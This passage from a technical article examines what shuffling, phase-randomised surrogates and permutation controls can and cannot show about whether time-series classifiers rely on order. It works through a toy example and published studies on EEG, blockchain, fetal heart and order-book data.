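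Block shuffles separate short-range from long-range structure. With blocks of ten steps, shuffling within blocks scrambles neighbours but keeps any rise or fall that lasts much longer than ten steps. Shuffling the order of the blocks keeps most neighbours together but scrambles these longer trends. Swapping the two halves of a 100-step window breaks up only one pair of neighbours but badly distorts a trend. If the values rise by 1 at every step, the swap changes the slope of the best-fitting line from 1 to −0.5.

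Shuffling the labels leaves every window intact but breaks the link between windows and labels, whatever that link depends on. All three classifiers in the worked example would score 50 percent against shuffled test labels, so the result would not show which cue each one uses.

Thäns and Latoschik used both kinds of shuffling on their virtual-reality frame timings. They shuffled the headset labels 7,000 times to check that the differences between headsets were larger than chance would produce. They also shuffled the frames within each recording to measure how much of those differences depended on frame order. For sessions with the same song and settings, they described each recording by the catch22 features, the mean and the standard deviation. Shuffling the frames reduced the typical difference between two headsets from 0.328 to 0.124, on a scale from 0 to 1.

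### The worked example under each control

The next table shows the effect of shuffling the worked example's test windows without changing the three classifiers. The blocks are ten steps long.

| Scrambling of the test windows | Level | Order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Fresh or fixed permutation | 99.9% | 50% | about 73% |
| Within blocks | 99.9% | about 56% | about 92% |
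| Order of the blocks | 99.9% | about 99% | over 99.9% |
| Halves swapped | 99.9% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Phases randomised | 99.9% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

After a full permutation, the autocorrelation r averages about −0.01 in both classes, so the order classifier labels nearly every window B. The combined classifier still classifies nearly all of class B correctly, but only about 47 percent of class A, because its two scores nearly cancel there. The scores also nearly cancelled in class B when the offset was missing.

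The combined classifier therefore loses about 27 points, although level alone would give 99.9 percent. The loss is this large because scrambling sets r to about zero, which is typical of class B, so r becomes false evidence for class B in class A sequences.

The order classifier performs almost as well under three of the controls as it does on unshuffled sequences, because it depends only on neighbouring values. A researcher who used only the swapped-halves control might wrongly conclude that it ignores order.

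### Scrambling at test time and retraining

As with other ablations, scrambling only the test windows measures how much a trained classifier relies on order, while retraining on scrambled windows tests whether the task needs order. In the worked example, a flexible model trained and tested on windows that each have a fresh permutation could learn to use the mean and return to over 99 percent accuracy. Retraining would then remove almost all of the combined classifier's 27-point loss from test-time scrambling.

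Retraining on shuffled windows does not always bring accuracy down to chance, even when order is the only intended cue. Suppose class B has no offset, so both classes have a mean of 0. The window mean still varies more in class A (a standard error of 0.17, against 0.10 in class B) because neighbouring values there are similar. Shuffling a window does not change its mean, so a classifier that answers A whenever the mean is more than 0.13 from zero would still be right about 63 percent of the time.

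Researchers can also shuffle the training data alone. *MambaTG* (2026) presents a model that predicts which links will form in a changing network, and tests it with the history shuffled in training, at test time, or both. For the training-only version, the paper shuffles each history once and keeps that order throughout training. Reshuffling a history each time the model used it would have produced many versions of one example, which can itself improve a model.

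A test-time result can be misleading if it uses only one measure of performance. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) shuffled the order of events in the records of about 63,000 elderly patients 50 times and tested a trained network on the shuffled records. Most measures got worse, but recall, the share of hospitalised patients that the network identified, went up. Similarly, the order classifier in the worked example identifies nearly all of class B after scrambling because it answers B almost every time.

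In the same study, the network used the order of events, but two simpler models with no access to that order predicted hospital admissions better. With events in their original order, the network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.702, compared with 0.733 for a linear model and 0.710 for a random forest.

Shuffling can also change which label is correct. *Deep learning for classifying dynamical states from time series via recurrence plots* (2025) trained networks to recognise the kind of process that produced a series, then gave them shuffled series. All three networks labelled most of these stochastic (random), and one gave that label a probability of 99.7 percent. This is a reasonable answer for a shuffled series, so it would be a mistake to count it as an error.

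### Scrambling only the timestamps

When a sequence records events at irregular times, a researcher can scramble the timing separately from the events. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026) did this in *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* with transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. They represented each transaction by the time since the previous one and a description of what it did. Their classifiers had to distinguish ordinary users from two kinds of bot.

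The validation data for a trained transformer was scrambled in three ways. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

| Scrambled | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5733 |
| Time gaps only | 0.5657 |
| Transactions only | 0.5512 |
| Everything | 0.5485 |

Bartnicki and Chudziak infer that the order of the transactions matters more to the model than their timing. But both partial scrambles also separate each transaction from its own time gap, so neither completely isolates one kind of order. The differences are also small. The unscrambled score had a standard deviation of 0.023 across training runs, so the 0.008 drop from scrambling the time gaps would be convincing only if it recurred in most runs.

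### Surrogates that keep the power spectrum

Shuffling removes smoothness and all more complicated structure, while phase randomisation keeps the smoothness and removes most of the rest. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) made phase randomisation part of a general method in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, although they credit the algorithm to earlier researchers. They compared a series with artificial copies, called surrogates, that shared only its simpler properties, to test whether the original contained signs of chaos or anything else that a linear random process could not produce.

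The algorithm starts with the Fourier transform of a window of n values:

Xₖ = Σ xₜ e^(−2πikt/n)

Each Xₖ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of one wave and whose phase gives where its peaks fall. The algorithm multiplies each Xₖ by e^(iφₖ), where φₖ is a random angle, and transforms the result back into a series. Each positive frequency and its negative counterpart get opposite angles, which keeps the new values real.

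The factor e^(iφₖ) has magnitude 1, so the power spectrum |Xₖ|² stays the same. Phase randomisation leaves the zero-frequency component unchanged, which preserves the mean. The rest of the spectrum determines the variance and the autocorrelation at every lag, so these are preserved too, with the autocorrelation computed as if the window's last value were next to its first. The control tests whether a classifier relies on structure beyond autocorrelation. The order classifier does not, so it still scores 99.5 percent on phase-randomised windows.

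Phase randomisation destroys anything that depends on how the waves that make up a sequence line up. A short pulse, for example, consists of many waves that peak at the same step, and random phases spread it over the whole window. The control also removes the difference between slow rises and sharp falls. Theiler and colleagues mention another pattern, common in financial data, where past values help predict the size of the next value but not its sign. Phase randomisation removes this too.

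Basic phase randomisation does not preserve the histogram, because adding many waves with random phases gives roughly normal values. Theiler and colleagues therefore proposed an amplitude-adjusted version, which creates a phase-randomised series and then rearranges the original values to match its rank order. The result is a permutation of the original window that approximately keeps its autocorrelation. *Surrogate time series* gives an example of a series with striking bursts but no structure beyond its histogram and autocorrelation.

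The Fourier transform also treats a difference between the first and last values as a sudden jump, which can add false rapid fluctuations to the surrogate. Theiler and colleagues recommend trimming the series so that its ends match. This is often impossible with a classifier that needs fixed-length windows, and prices seldom end a window where they began.

#### Surrogates for neural classifiers

*EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) fine-tuned four large pretrained EEG models on tasks such as recognising imagined hand movements, then tested them on phase-randomised recordings. All three performance measures fell for every model on all four datasets. The paper attributes this to the models' use of temporal structure.

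Some of the drop may instead come from losing the time differences between electrodes. According to the paper's formula, the method replaces the original phases in every channel with the same random phases, so waves of the same frequency peak at the same moment at every electrode. Adding the same random angle to each channel's own phase would have kept the time differences.

Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026), in *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, approximately preserved these differences. They used an improved version of the amplitude-adjusted surrogates and, for each of five pretrained EEG models, trained a linear classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the input was a real recording or a surrogate.

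Because such surrogates do not match the original spectrum exactly, Avramidis and colleagues compared the results with a classifier that received only the spectrum. Two models, REVE and LaBraM, clearly distinguished real recordings from surrogates. A third was only slightly better than the spectrum alone, and the other two were no better. The researchers note that the surrogates also lose changes in signal power over the course of a recording, so a model could succeed by detecting those changes rather than the shape of individual waves. The test also measures only what information a model's activity contains, which a classifier built on that activity might not use.

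Another study shows why it matters whether a shuffle moves all channels together. Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani (2026), in *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings*, used linear regression to reconstruct one electrode's signal from the others. Reconstruction was much worse on surrogate data, which they attribute partly to the loss of temporal structure. But their regression uses only values recorded at the same moment, so shuffling whole time steps would not affect it. The drop presumably came from disrupting the relations between electrodes.

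The opposite control keeps the phases and changes the spectrum. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) applies it to EEG classifiers and includes a sham version, which takes each signal apart and rebuilds it with its original spectrum. If accuracy falls on the sham version, the procedure itself is damaging the signals.

### The fixed-permutation study

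Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, used a fixed permutation to test how much order matters in the UCR archive. They drew one random reordering of the time steps, applied it to every training and test series in a dataset, and retrained the classifiers. A method that treats each time step as a column in a table would be unaffected, but they expected methods that rely on local patterns to do much worse wherever order matters.

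They chose two such methods, MiniRocket and catch22, and tested them on the 112 datasets whose series all have the same length. Each method had five runs on the original data and five on the permuted data, with different random seeds and different splits into training and test sets. A dataset passed the test, meaning that order contributed little, if the average accuracy did not fall or if

|original accuracy − permuted accuracy| ≤ SD(original) + SD(permuted)

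where SD is the standard deviation over the five runs. They also tried a looser rule that allowed twice this difference.

| Datasets that passed, out of 112 | MiniRocket | catch22 |
|---|---|---|
| Within one summed standard deviation | 38 (34%) | 36 (32%) |
| Within two | 55 (49%) | 56 (50%) |

For each method, the average accuracy on 12 of these datasets was at least as high after the permutation as before it.

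Zhang and colleagues also compared HIVE-COTE 2.0 with Rotation Forest, a collection of decision trees that treats each step as a column. By the same rule, Rotation Forest came close to HIVE-COTE 2.0 on 44 datasets, or 60 under the looser version. Most of these had also passed the permutation test.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is perfect alignment, where each position means the same thing in every series, as in Strawberry, a set of spectra. They count eight datasets of spectra in the archive and mention several others with similar alignment. Swelam and colleagues found that in 49 of the archive's 128 datasets, the values are ordered by something other than time, such as wavelength or position along a shape's outline. The people who prepared the outlines often started them at a standard point.

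The second cause is over-segmentation, which means cutting the series so carefully that the informative pattern appears at nearly the same place each time and hardly varies in shape. Zhang and colleagues give UMD as an example. Its series are not perfectly aligned, but a table method with enough training data can learn to handle the small shifts. A classifier that monitors a continuous signal would have to find the pattern first.

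### What a fixed permutation leaves in place

A fixed permutation is reversible. Anyone who knows the reordering can undo it, so the permuted data contain exactly as much information about the labels as the original data. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) expresses this with a formula. The paper applies it to the successive layers of a network, but it works equally well for time steps:

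I(A; T) = I(A; B) + I(A; T | B)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A is the class, T is the ordered window, and B is the same values without their order. The last term is the information about the class that only the order provides. Using a new permutation for each window removes this term, while using the same permutation for every window preserves it.

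In the worked example, a fixed permutation scatters values that were neighbours in class A, but they still correlate at 0.5. With enough training data, a flexible classifier could find the 99 informative pairs of columns among 4,950 and match the order classifier's 99.5 percent, even if class B had no offset. A network with short filters would miss most of the pairs because their columns are no longer close together.

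*Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) compared the two kinds of permutation on brain scans of three people listening to speech. It trained two networks to identify a speech segment from seven successive scans, and retrained both for each condition. The score was the percentage of cases in which the correct segment ranked in the top ten of about 2,000.

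| Change in score (percentage points) | Fixed permutation | Separate permutation for each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | +0.33 | −10.90 |
| NOEMA, a network with local filters | −4.26 | −18.46 |

The first layer of the fully connected network has a separate weight for every input, so it can adapt to any fixed permutation by learning the same weights in a different order. NOEMA applies the same filters along the sequence and benefits when neighbouring scans stay together. But both networks lost far more performance when each sample had its own permutation than when all samples shared one. A researcher who tested the fully connected network with only a fixed permutation might have concluded that the timing of the scans was irrelevant.

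Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection by defining temporal information as the relation between values within a short stretch of the series, wherever that stretch begins. A fixed permutation breaks up those stretches, so their test can show that a method did not need local patterns to reach its accuracy on a dataset. This is narrower than showing that order does not matter.

The test also cannot confirm that classifiers use aligned values to solve the datasets that passed, though Swelam and colleagues likewise take the result as evidence that they do. A fixed permutation preserves both each window's histogram and its position-locked values, and either could keep accuracy high. The histogram is an especially plausible explanation for catch22, which summarises the whole series and does not record the value at each step. Repeating the study with a fresh permutation for each window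 would separate the two explanations, because this keeps the histogram but destroys the positions.

#### A rule that noisy datasets pass easily

The decision rule allows larger drops in accuracy on datasets where accuracy varies more from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation is s both before and after the permutation. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard error of s√(2/5), or 0.63s. The rule accepts a drop of 2s, which is 3.2 standard errors and would be significant in an ordinary t-test, with a p-value of about 0.01. The looser rule accepts a drop of more than six standard errors.

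Small test sets make this worse. With 30 test windows and a true accuracy of 80 percent, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a dataset could pass even if accuracy fell from 80 to 66 percent. A dataset can also pass because the classifier was barely better than guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

The 12 datasets without any drop allow a rough correction. Where the permutation made no real difference, average accuracy should rise about as often as it falls, which suggests about 24 unaffected datasets for each method. That is 21 percent of the 112, instead of 36 or 38, but still a substantial part of the archive.

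### UCR Augmented

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, UCR Augmented, in which values at fixed positions are less useful. They misaligned the series by adding padding of random length to both ends. They decided against removing the datasets that resemble tables because this would have left far fewer for comparison, and it is often unclear which ones to remove.

Each series is first z-normalised, then padded. A random number of the padding steps, from none to all, go at the start, and the rest go at the end. The padding begins at the first or last value of the series and drifts away from it in random steps with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is almost flat. With 20 percent padding, a pattern in a 100-step series can start up to 20 steps later than before.

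They compared seven classifiers, each from a different family, on series padded by 10 to 50 percent of their original length. Even at 10 percent, all seven became significantly less accurate across the archive. Rotation Forest lost the most accuracy and was significantly worse than each of the other six. The Canonical Interval Forest, which computes statistics over randomly chosen stretches but uses the same start and end points in every series, had the second-largest decline.

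The Shapelet Transform Classifier was the most robust. It searches each series for short characteristic patterns and ignores where they occur. MiniRocket was significantly better on the original archive, but with 10 percent padding the difference was no longer significant. MiniRocket and WEASEL, which also examine many short stretches, did relatively well too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that shapelet methods, which researchers have neglected because they are slow to train, deserve more attention.

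They rank the declines by the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. A p-value reflects both how consistently accuracy fell across datasets and how far it fell, so a method with many small losses could appear more affected than one with a few large losses.

Misalignment is a sensible test for a classifier that must find patterns in a continuous signal. It is less suitable for spectra, where a good method should use the fixed positions. The padding also leaves much of each series' histogram intact, since it adds only values close to the series' first and last values. A classifier could still do well on UCR Augmented by using a feature such as the skew of the values, without using their order.

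## What a shuffling result can show

Researchers usually infer that a model ignores order if shuffling hardly changes its score, and that it uses order if the score falls. Both inferences depend on assumptions that the shuffled score alone cannot confirm.

### No drop, so the model ignores order

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Scrambling removed the order that the model could have used.
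2. A model that relied on that order would have lost a noticeable part of its score.
3. The score did not fall noticeably.
4. Therefore, the model does not rely on order.

The first premise fails if the scrambling preserves the relevant order, as swapping the halves of a window did for the order classifier. The second fails if another cue predicts the label just as well.

Shuffling can remove information without changing the measure used to detect the loss. Thäns and Latoschik shuffled the frame timings in a balanced sample of their virtual-reality recordings. All 45 pairs of headset groups differed significantly both before and after the shuffle, but the typical size of the differences fell from 0.145 to 0.130. Counting only the significant pairs would have missed this effect of order. In the sessions with the same song and settings, the number of significant pairs fell from 41 to 29.

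When Bartnicki and Chudziak scrambled everything in their data on Ethereum accounts, their transformer kept over 95 percent of its Matthews correlation. They concluded that it mainly used how often each kind of transaction and time gap occurred. They also concluded that Ethereum activity resembles an unordered bag of transactions, partly because boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) did better with counts than any sequence model.

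| Model | Main input | Intact | Fully scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Counts and summary statistics | 0.754 | |
| Flattened transformer | Ordered tokens | 0.660 | |
| Linear classifier | Token frequencies and neighbouring pairs | 0.630 | |
| Two-way LSTM | Ordered transactions | 0.619 | |
| Hierarchical transformer | Ordered transactions | 0.573 | 0.549 |

The drop of 0.025 is about one standard deviation of the intact score across training runs. This drop and the smaller one from scrambling only the time gaps would each be convincing if it recurred in most runs. But Bartnicki and Chudziak give only one score for each kind of scrambling, so the published figures don't show whether the network used order slightly or not at all.

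They scrambled only the hierarchical transformer, which was the weakest of the five models. If it had worked mainly by counting, it should have come close to the trees, which received the counts directly. It scored 0.18 lower, so it was not very good at counting either. A network that has learned little from its input is poor evidence about what the input contains. The flattened transformer would have been a better choice because it identified more of both kinds of bot than the trees did, although it also mislabelled more ordinary users.

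The trees' score also depends partly on order. One of their inputs measures how well an account's history compresses under the Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated stretches and is therefore sensitive to order. The time gaps are differences between successive transactions, so even a simple count of them contains some information about sequence. The trees may also have had more data than the transformer, whose input was limited to 256 tokens, or about 85 transactions at three tokens each, while counts can cover an account's whole history.

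The linear classifier could provide a cleaner test. Its input includes counts of neighbouring pairs, so retraining it without them would show whether local order adds anything to the counts of individual elements.

### When the data contain order that the model ignores

Even if a model ignores order completely, that is only weak evidence that order is useless. The model may have had too little training data, or an unsuitable design, to learn to use it. Concluding that the order in the data is uninformative requires assuming that the model would otherwise have learned to use it.

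A model can ignore the order of its inputs even when that order is informative. In 2022, researchers shuffled the inputs of three transformers that predicted exchange rates. The average error of each changed by only about 0.1 percent, while the error of a plain linear model rose by 27 percent. The transformers apparently did not use order. But the order was informative, because a rule that repeated the latest exchange rate had about 45 percent less error than the best transformer, and shuffling removes the information about which value came last.

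The same experiment shows why such a result applies to a trained model and not to a type of network. On hourly readings from electrical equipment, which have a clearer repeating pattern, shuffling raised the error of two of the transformers by 73 and 57 percent. The third transformer's error changed by only 2 percent, but its forecasts were already poor, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The type of scrambling mattered too. On exchange rates, swapping the two halves of the input raised the linear model's error by 47 percent, compared with 27 percent for a full shuffle. This fits a model that relies mostly on recent values, since the swap replaces all of them with old ones, while a shuffle replaces them with a mixture. On the hourly readings, the swap raised the error by 5 percent and the full shuffle by 81 percent. Half the input was probably a whole number of days, in which case the swap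 would not have shifted the daily cycle.

### A drop, so the model uses order

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. The score fell by more than chance would explain.
2. Scrambling changed only the order of the values.
3. The score fell because the model lost evidence that it had been using, and not because the scrambled windows were unlike its training data.
4. Therefore, the model owed part of its original score to order.

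A drop in accuracy after shuffling proves that the classifier's output depends on order in some way, because reordering cannot affect a classifier that uses only level-like features. The drop does not establish whether this dependence helped the classifier with intact windows.

A variation on the worked example shows that shuffling can sharply reduce accuracy even when order contributed nothing to the original score. Suppose class B is now as smooth as class A, so that only the mean distinguishes them. A classifier labels a window B if its mean is above 0.5, but a check for faulty sensors makes it output A whenever the autocorrelation r is below 0.2. The check affects only about one in a thousand intact windows, and the classifier is right about 99.8 percent of the time. Shuffling brings r close to zero, which triggers the check in about 98 percent of windows and lowers accuracy to 51 percent,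 almost the largest drop possible.

A neural network could acquire such a check without anyone building it in. If all its training windows were smooth, training did not determine how it should respond to jagged ones.

### Shuffled heart recordings

This problem affects a comparison of models for monitoring fetuses. Cardiotocography records a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Wong, Shankar and colleagues trained over a dozen models to distinguish recordings of normal pregnancies from recordings of pregnancies that ended in stillbirth, early death or oxygen deprivation (*Large Language Models Surpass Domain-Specific Architectures for Cardiotocography*, 2025). The test set had 2,500 segments of 20 minutes each.

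They then cut each recording into ten-second pieces, shuffled the pieces and tested the models without retraining them. The scores in the table are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows what share of its advantage over guessing each model lost.

| Model | Intact | Shuffled | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (SE-ResNet) | 0.824 | 0.675 | 46% |
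| Mantis, a pretrained time-series model | 0.824 | 0.705 | 37% |
| Llama-8B, given the numbers as text | 0.849 | 0.813 | 10% |
| Small convolutional encoder | 0.833 | 0.816 | 5% |
| Llama-1B, given that encoder's output | 0.834 | 0.664 | 51% |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the text-based language models depended less on exact order and more on properties such as the range and variability of the heart rate. The convolutional network's larger loss would then mean it used order more. But it could also mean that the network performs poorly on recordings that jump every ten seconds.

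The small encoder gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. It applies short filters and averages their output over the whole recording, so the order of distant pieces can hardly affect it, yet it did as well on intact recordings as the larger convolutional network. Long-range order was therefore not needed to reach that score, and the larger network's loss of 0.149 does not measure how much such order helps in this task.

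Feeding the encoder's output into Llama-1B left the score on intact sequences almost unchanged at 0.834, but the score on shuffled sequences fell to 0.664. The language model made the classifier depend strongly on order without making it more accurate. The classifier may have replaced one good cue with another, or it may just have become fragile.

In another of the study's tests, Wong and colleagues set the contraction channel to zero. The large convolutional network still scored 0.815, while Llama-8B fell to 0.749. Because the convolutional network tolerated this change well but shuffling badly, its loss under shuffling could reflect a reliance on order rather than a general weakness with altered input. However, contraction signals are often missing in practice, and the training recordings could have up to half their data missing, so a blank channel may have been more familiar to the network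 than a shuffled recording.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the drops may not come from order alone, because their procedure could also disturb other statistics. Reordering whole pieces of a recording cannot change its mean or spread, but they also masked random segments, which can change both. If a mask set a tenth of the values to zero in a recording with a steady heart rate of 140, the average would fall to 126. The published scores don't separate the effects of reordering and masking, so some of the drop could come from the changed average.

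### Which part of the model depends on order

A drop in the score also does not show which part of a model depends on order. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) examined three forecasting systems built around pretrained language models. The systems' developers hoped that a model trained on sequences of words would also be good at forecasting sequences of measurements. Tan and colleagues trained a version of each system with the language model removed, then shuffled the inputs of both versions. The table gives the increase in error on hourly readings from electrical equipment (ETTh1) and on weekly influenza figures (Illness).

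| System | ETTh1, with language model | ETTh1, without | Illness, with language model | Illness, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 51.8% | 56.0% | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| OneFitsAll | 62.1% | 58.6% | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| CALF | 50.5% | 56.2% | 113.0% | 118.0% |

The systems were about as sensitive to shuffling without the language models, so the dependence on order probably comes largely from simpler parts, such as a linear layer that gives each position its own weight. Anyone who tested only the full systems could have taken these increases as evidence that the language models had learned to use temporal order.

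Tan and colleagues conclude that the language models have no special ability to represent order in time series. The ETTh1 figures fit this conclusion well, but the influenza figures are less clear, since shuffling reduced accuracy noticeably more with the language model than without it in two of the three systems. Greater sensitivity to order would not necessarily be an advantage. Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, Time-LLM did worse than at least one simplified version in all 26 comparisons.

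### Using order without benefiting from it

Even if a drop shows that a model relies on order, the model might still be worse than one that ignores it. The network that predicted hospital admissions, for example, did worse than a linear model and a random forest that had no access to order.

*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* suggests that an elderly patient's risk over the next year depends mostly on which conditions and medicines they have, and much less on the order in which these appeared. It also proposes why shuffling helped the network identify more of the patients who went to hospital. The network gives less weight to older events. British family doctors often record a lasting condition in full only at the first diagnosis, so a serious illness can appear once, many years back, and have little effect on the prediction.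 Shuffling sometimes moves it to a more recent date. If this is right, the network's use of order was partly a mistake.

The comparison with order-free models is also limited, because the models differ in more than their access to order. The network scored slightly higher than the linear model in cross-validation on the training patients (0.712 against 0.705), but lower on the test patients (0.702 against 0.733). The random forest fell from 0.734 in cross-validation to 0.710 on the test patients. These shifts are about as large as the gaps between the models. The study therefore gives good evidence that this network gained no clear advantage from order, but weaker evidence that no other model could.

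### What retraining adds

In the sensor-check example, a new classifier trained on shuffled windows would learn to use the mean and get back to about 99.8 percent, which would show that order was never necessary for the task.

*Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) uses retraining to test a sentence classifier. The classifier was supposed to use a trajectory, the path a sentence's representation follows as the sentence unfolds. But many control sentences contained the word "that", which might have been enough to identify them. According to the paper, a classifier relying on such a word should do about as well after being retrained on shuffled trajectories.

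If the retrained classifier failed, the word alone could not explain the original score. If it succeeded, the word would be a sufficient cue, but the original classifier might still have used the trajectory.

The networks in *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* had also trained on shuffled scans, so poor tolerance for altered inputs does not explain their losses. However, in the test where each sample had its own permutation, that permutation stayed the same throughout training. The networks could have partly memorised those arrangements, which would not help them with new samples.

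### Shuffling one part of the window

An experiment can also control for unfamiliar inputs without retraining, by applying the same alteration to different parts of the window. If the jaggedness of the altered inputs caused the result, the result should be similar whichever part was jagged.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Price Charts Rhyme*, did this with models that rank American shares by expected return over the next five days. Each model takes a picture of the last 20 trading days, showing daily prices, a moving average and trading volume. The first is a convolutional network trained to predict returns from such charts. The second, DINO, is an image model pretrained on ordinary pictures. It finds the 1,000 past charts most similar to the current one and averages the returns that followed them. The third, FT-DINO, works the same way, but has been trained further to treat charts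 followed by similar returns as more alike.

Chen and colleagues divided the 20 days into four blocks of five and shuffled the days within one block at a time. They also changed the order of the first three blocks. The table gives the Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its variability) of a portfolio that buys the top tenth of shares and sells the bottom tenth.

| Alteration | Convolutional network | DINO | FT-DINO |
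|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.46 | 2.81 | 6.37 |
| Days 1–5 shuffled | 4.55 | 2.90 | 6.45 |
| Days 6–10 shuffled | 4.71 | 2.76 | 6.29 |
| Days 11–15 shuffled | 4.59 | 2.77 | 6.36 |
| Days 16–20 shuffled | 2.32 | 2.65 | 4.37 |
| First three blocks reordered | 4.35 | 1.96 | 5.97 |

Shuffling the latest five days reduced the convolutional network's Sharpe ratio by about half and FT-DINO's by about a third. Shuffling any earlier block produced equally strange charts but made little difference, so the models do not simply fail on strange charts. DINO, by contrast, lost 30 percent of its Sharpe ratio when the earlier blocks changed places and only 6 percent when the latest days were shuffled. Each alteration hurt some models and had little effect on others, so neither can simply have made the chart unusable.

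The experiment is better evidence of which days matter than of what matters about them. Randomly shuffling five days puts a different day last four times out of five. It can also change how far the price appears to have moved over the block, because Chen and colleagues moved each day's price bar along with its volume. A model that used only the final closing price, a position-locked value, could therefore show the same drop as one that used the sequence of the last five days. Shuffling days 16 to 19 and leaving day 20 in place would help distinguish these two possibilities.

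Chen and colleagues also flipped the charts from left to right, which keeps every day next to the same neighbours but reverses the direction of time. FT-DINO's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.37 to −0.45, while DINO's fell by about half. This confirms that FT-DINO relies on more than which days are next to each other. It could again be responding to the direction of the price movements or to what is at the right-hand edge, where the latest day normally appears.

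### Time's direction in the order book

The most thorough of these designs compares two models that receive the same data, only one of which can use the order of that data. In *Neural Estimation of Irreversibility in Real and Simulated Limit Order Book Paths*, Yeo, Cha and Hwang (2026) trained networks to tell a stretch of order-book activity from the same stretch run backwards. Their main data covered 15 days of trading in Nvidia shares on Nasdaq in July 2026.

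Each stretch consists of six blocks of about ten updates. A block has 37 features that describe the book at its start and end, the changes in between and the time they took. Running a block backwards swaps its start and end, and turns a price rise into a fall and an offer's disappearance into an appearance. A network may therefore detect the direction of time from the contents of the blocks, whatever their order.

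The order-free network processes each block separately, then takes the mean and maximum of the results, so rearranging the blocks cannot affect its output. The order-sensitive network applies convolutional filters across neighbouring blocks. Yeo and colleagues scored each network by the average natural logarithm of the odds it gave to the true direction, divided by the number of updates. The score is in nats, and a network that could not tell the directions apart would score 0.

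The order-free network scored 0.0359 nats per update and the order-sensitive one 0.0537, so two thirds of the score was available without the order of the blocks. Over about 61 updates, these scores correspond to odds of roughly 9 to 1 and 27 to 1. The difference of 0.0179 nats per update is the apparent gain from order, but the second network might also have done better for other reasons, which Yeo and colleagues tested separately.

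| Condition | Order-free network | Order-sensitive network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, six blocks | 0.0359 | 0.0537 | 0.0179 |
| Clock features removed | 0.0126 | 0.0197 | 0.0071 |
| Clock features removed, blocks shuffled | 0.0126 | 0.0132 | 0.00055 |
| All features, one block only | 0.0232 | 0.0218 | −0.00135 |

The clock features record how long each block took and how many updates it contained. Shuffling the blocks would scramble this timing along with the state of the book, so Yeo and colleagues removed the clock features to test the order of the book's states alone. A gain of 0.0071 remained. When they shuffled the six blocks in each stretch and retrained the order-sensitive network, the gain fell by over 90 percent, to 0.00055. The retrained network had learned from shuffled blocks, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the drop.

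The order-sensitive network is also larger, with 12,929 parameters against 8,609. Size alone does not produce a gain, because the larger network did slightly worse with only one block, when there was no order between blocks to use. With all six blocks present but shuffled, it was only marginally better, which supports the same conclusion.

The remaining concern was that padding could reveal where a sequence begins and ends. A convolutional filter at either end extends past the available blocks, and the network fills the gap with zeros. When Yeo and colleagues instead joined the two ends into a circle, the gain with all features fell only from 0.0179 to 0.0160.

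These controls are strong evidence that the order of the blocks accounts for most of the 0.0071. They provide less evidence about the other 0.0108, which disappeared when the clock features were removed. It may reflect the order of the time intervals, but Yeo and colleagues ran the shuffled test only without the clock features. A sufficiently capable network could also recover the order of shuffled blocks, because each block records the book at both ends and the end of one block matches the start of the next. The small gain that remained after shuffling suggests that this network did little of that.

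Yeo and colleagues tested whether the order matters beyond one step. They sorted the states of the book into broad categories and built artificial sequences with exactly the same transitions between categories, but in a different order. The order-sensitive network's score fell by 30 percent, from 0.0537 to 0.0376. Some of the information therefore lies in sequences longer than one transition, or in details that the broad categories leave out.

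They also trained both networks on the output of a market simulator. The order-sensitive network scored 0.052, close to its 0.054 on real trading, but its gain over the order-free network was only 0.00065. The simulated market was therefore about as easy to tell from its reverse as the real one, but the order of the blocks contributed almost nothing. The order-sensitive network's score alone would not have revealed this difference between the two markets.

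The result held beyond Nvidia, with a positive gain for all 12 securities tested on each of the three test days. However, the gain shrank as the blocks got longer. With about 60 updates in every stretch, it was 0.0216 for blocks of five updates, 0.0179 for blocks of ten and 0.0020 for blocks of thirty. Longer blocks leave fewer boundaries between blocks, and more of the order falls inside them, where the test can't detect it.

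Detecting order in the book also did little to help predict prices. Yeo and colleagues added the networks' scores to a forecasting model that already used the current state of the book and its recent activity. They tested four securities at six forecast distances, and the scores changed the squared error by less than 0.12 percent in 22 of the 24 combinations.
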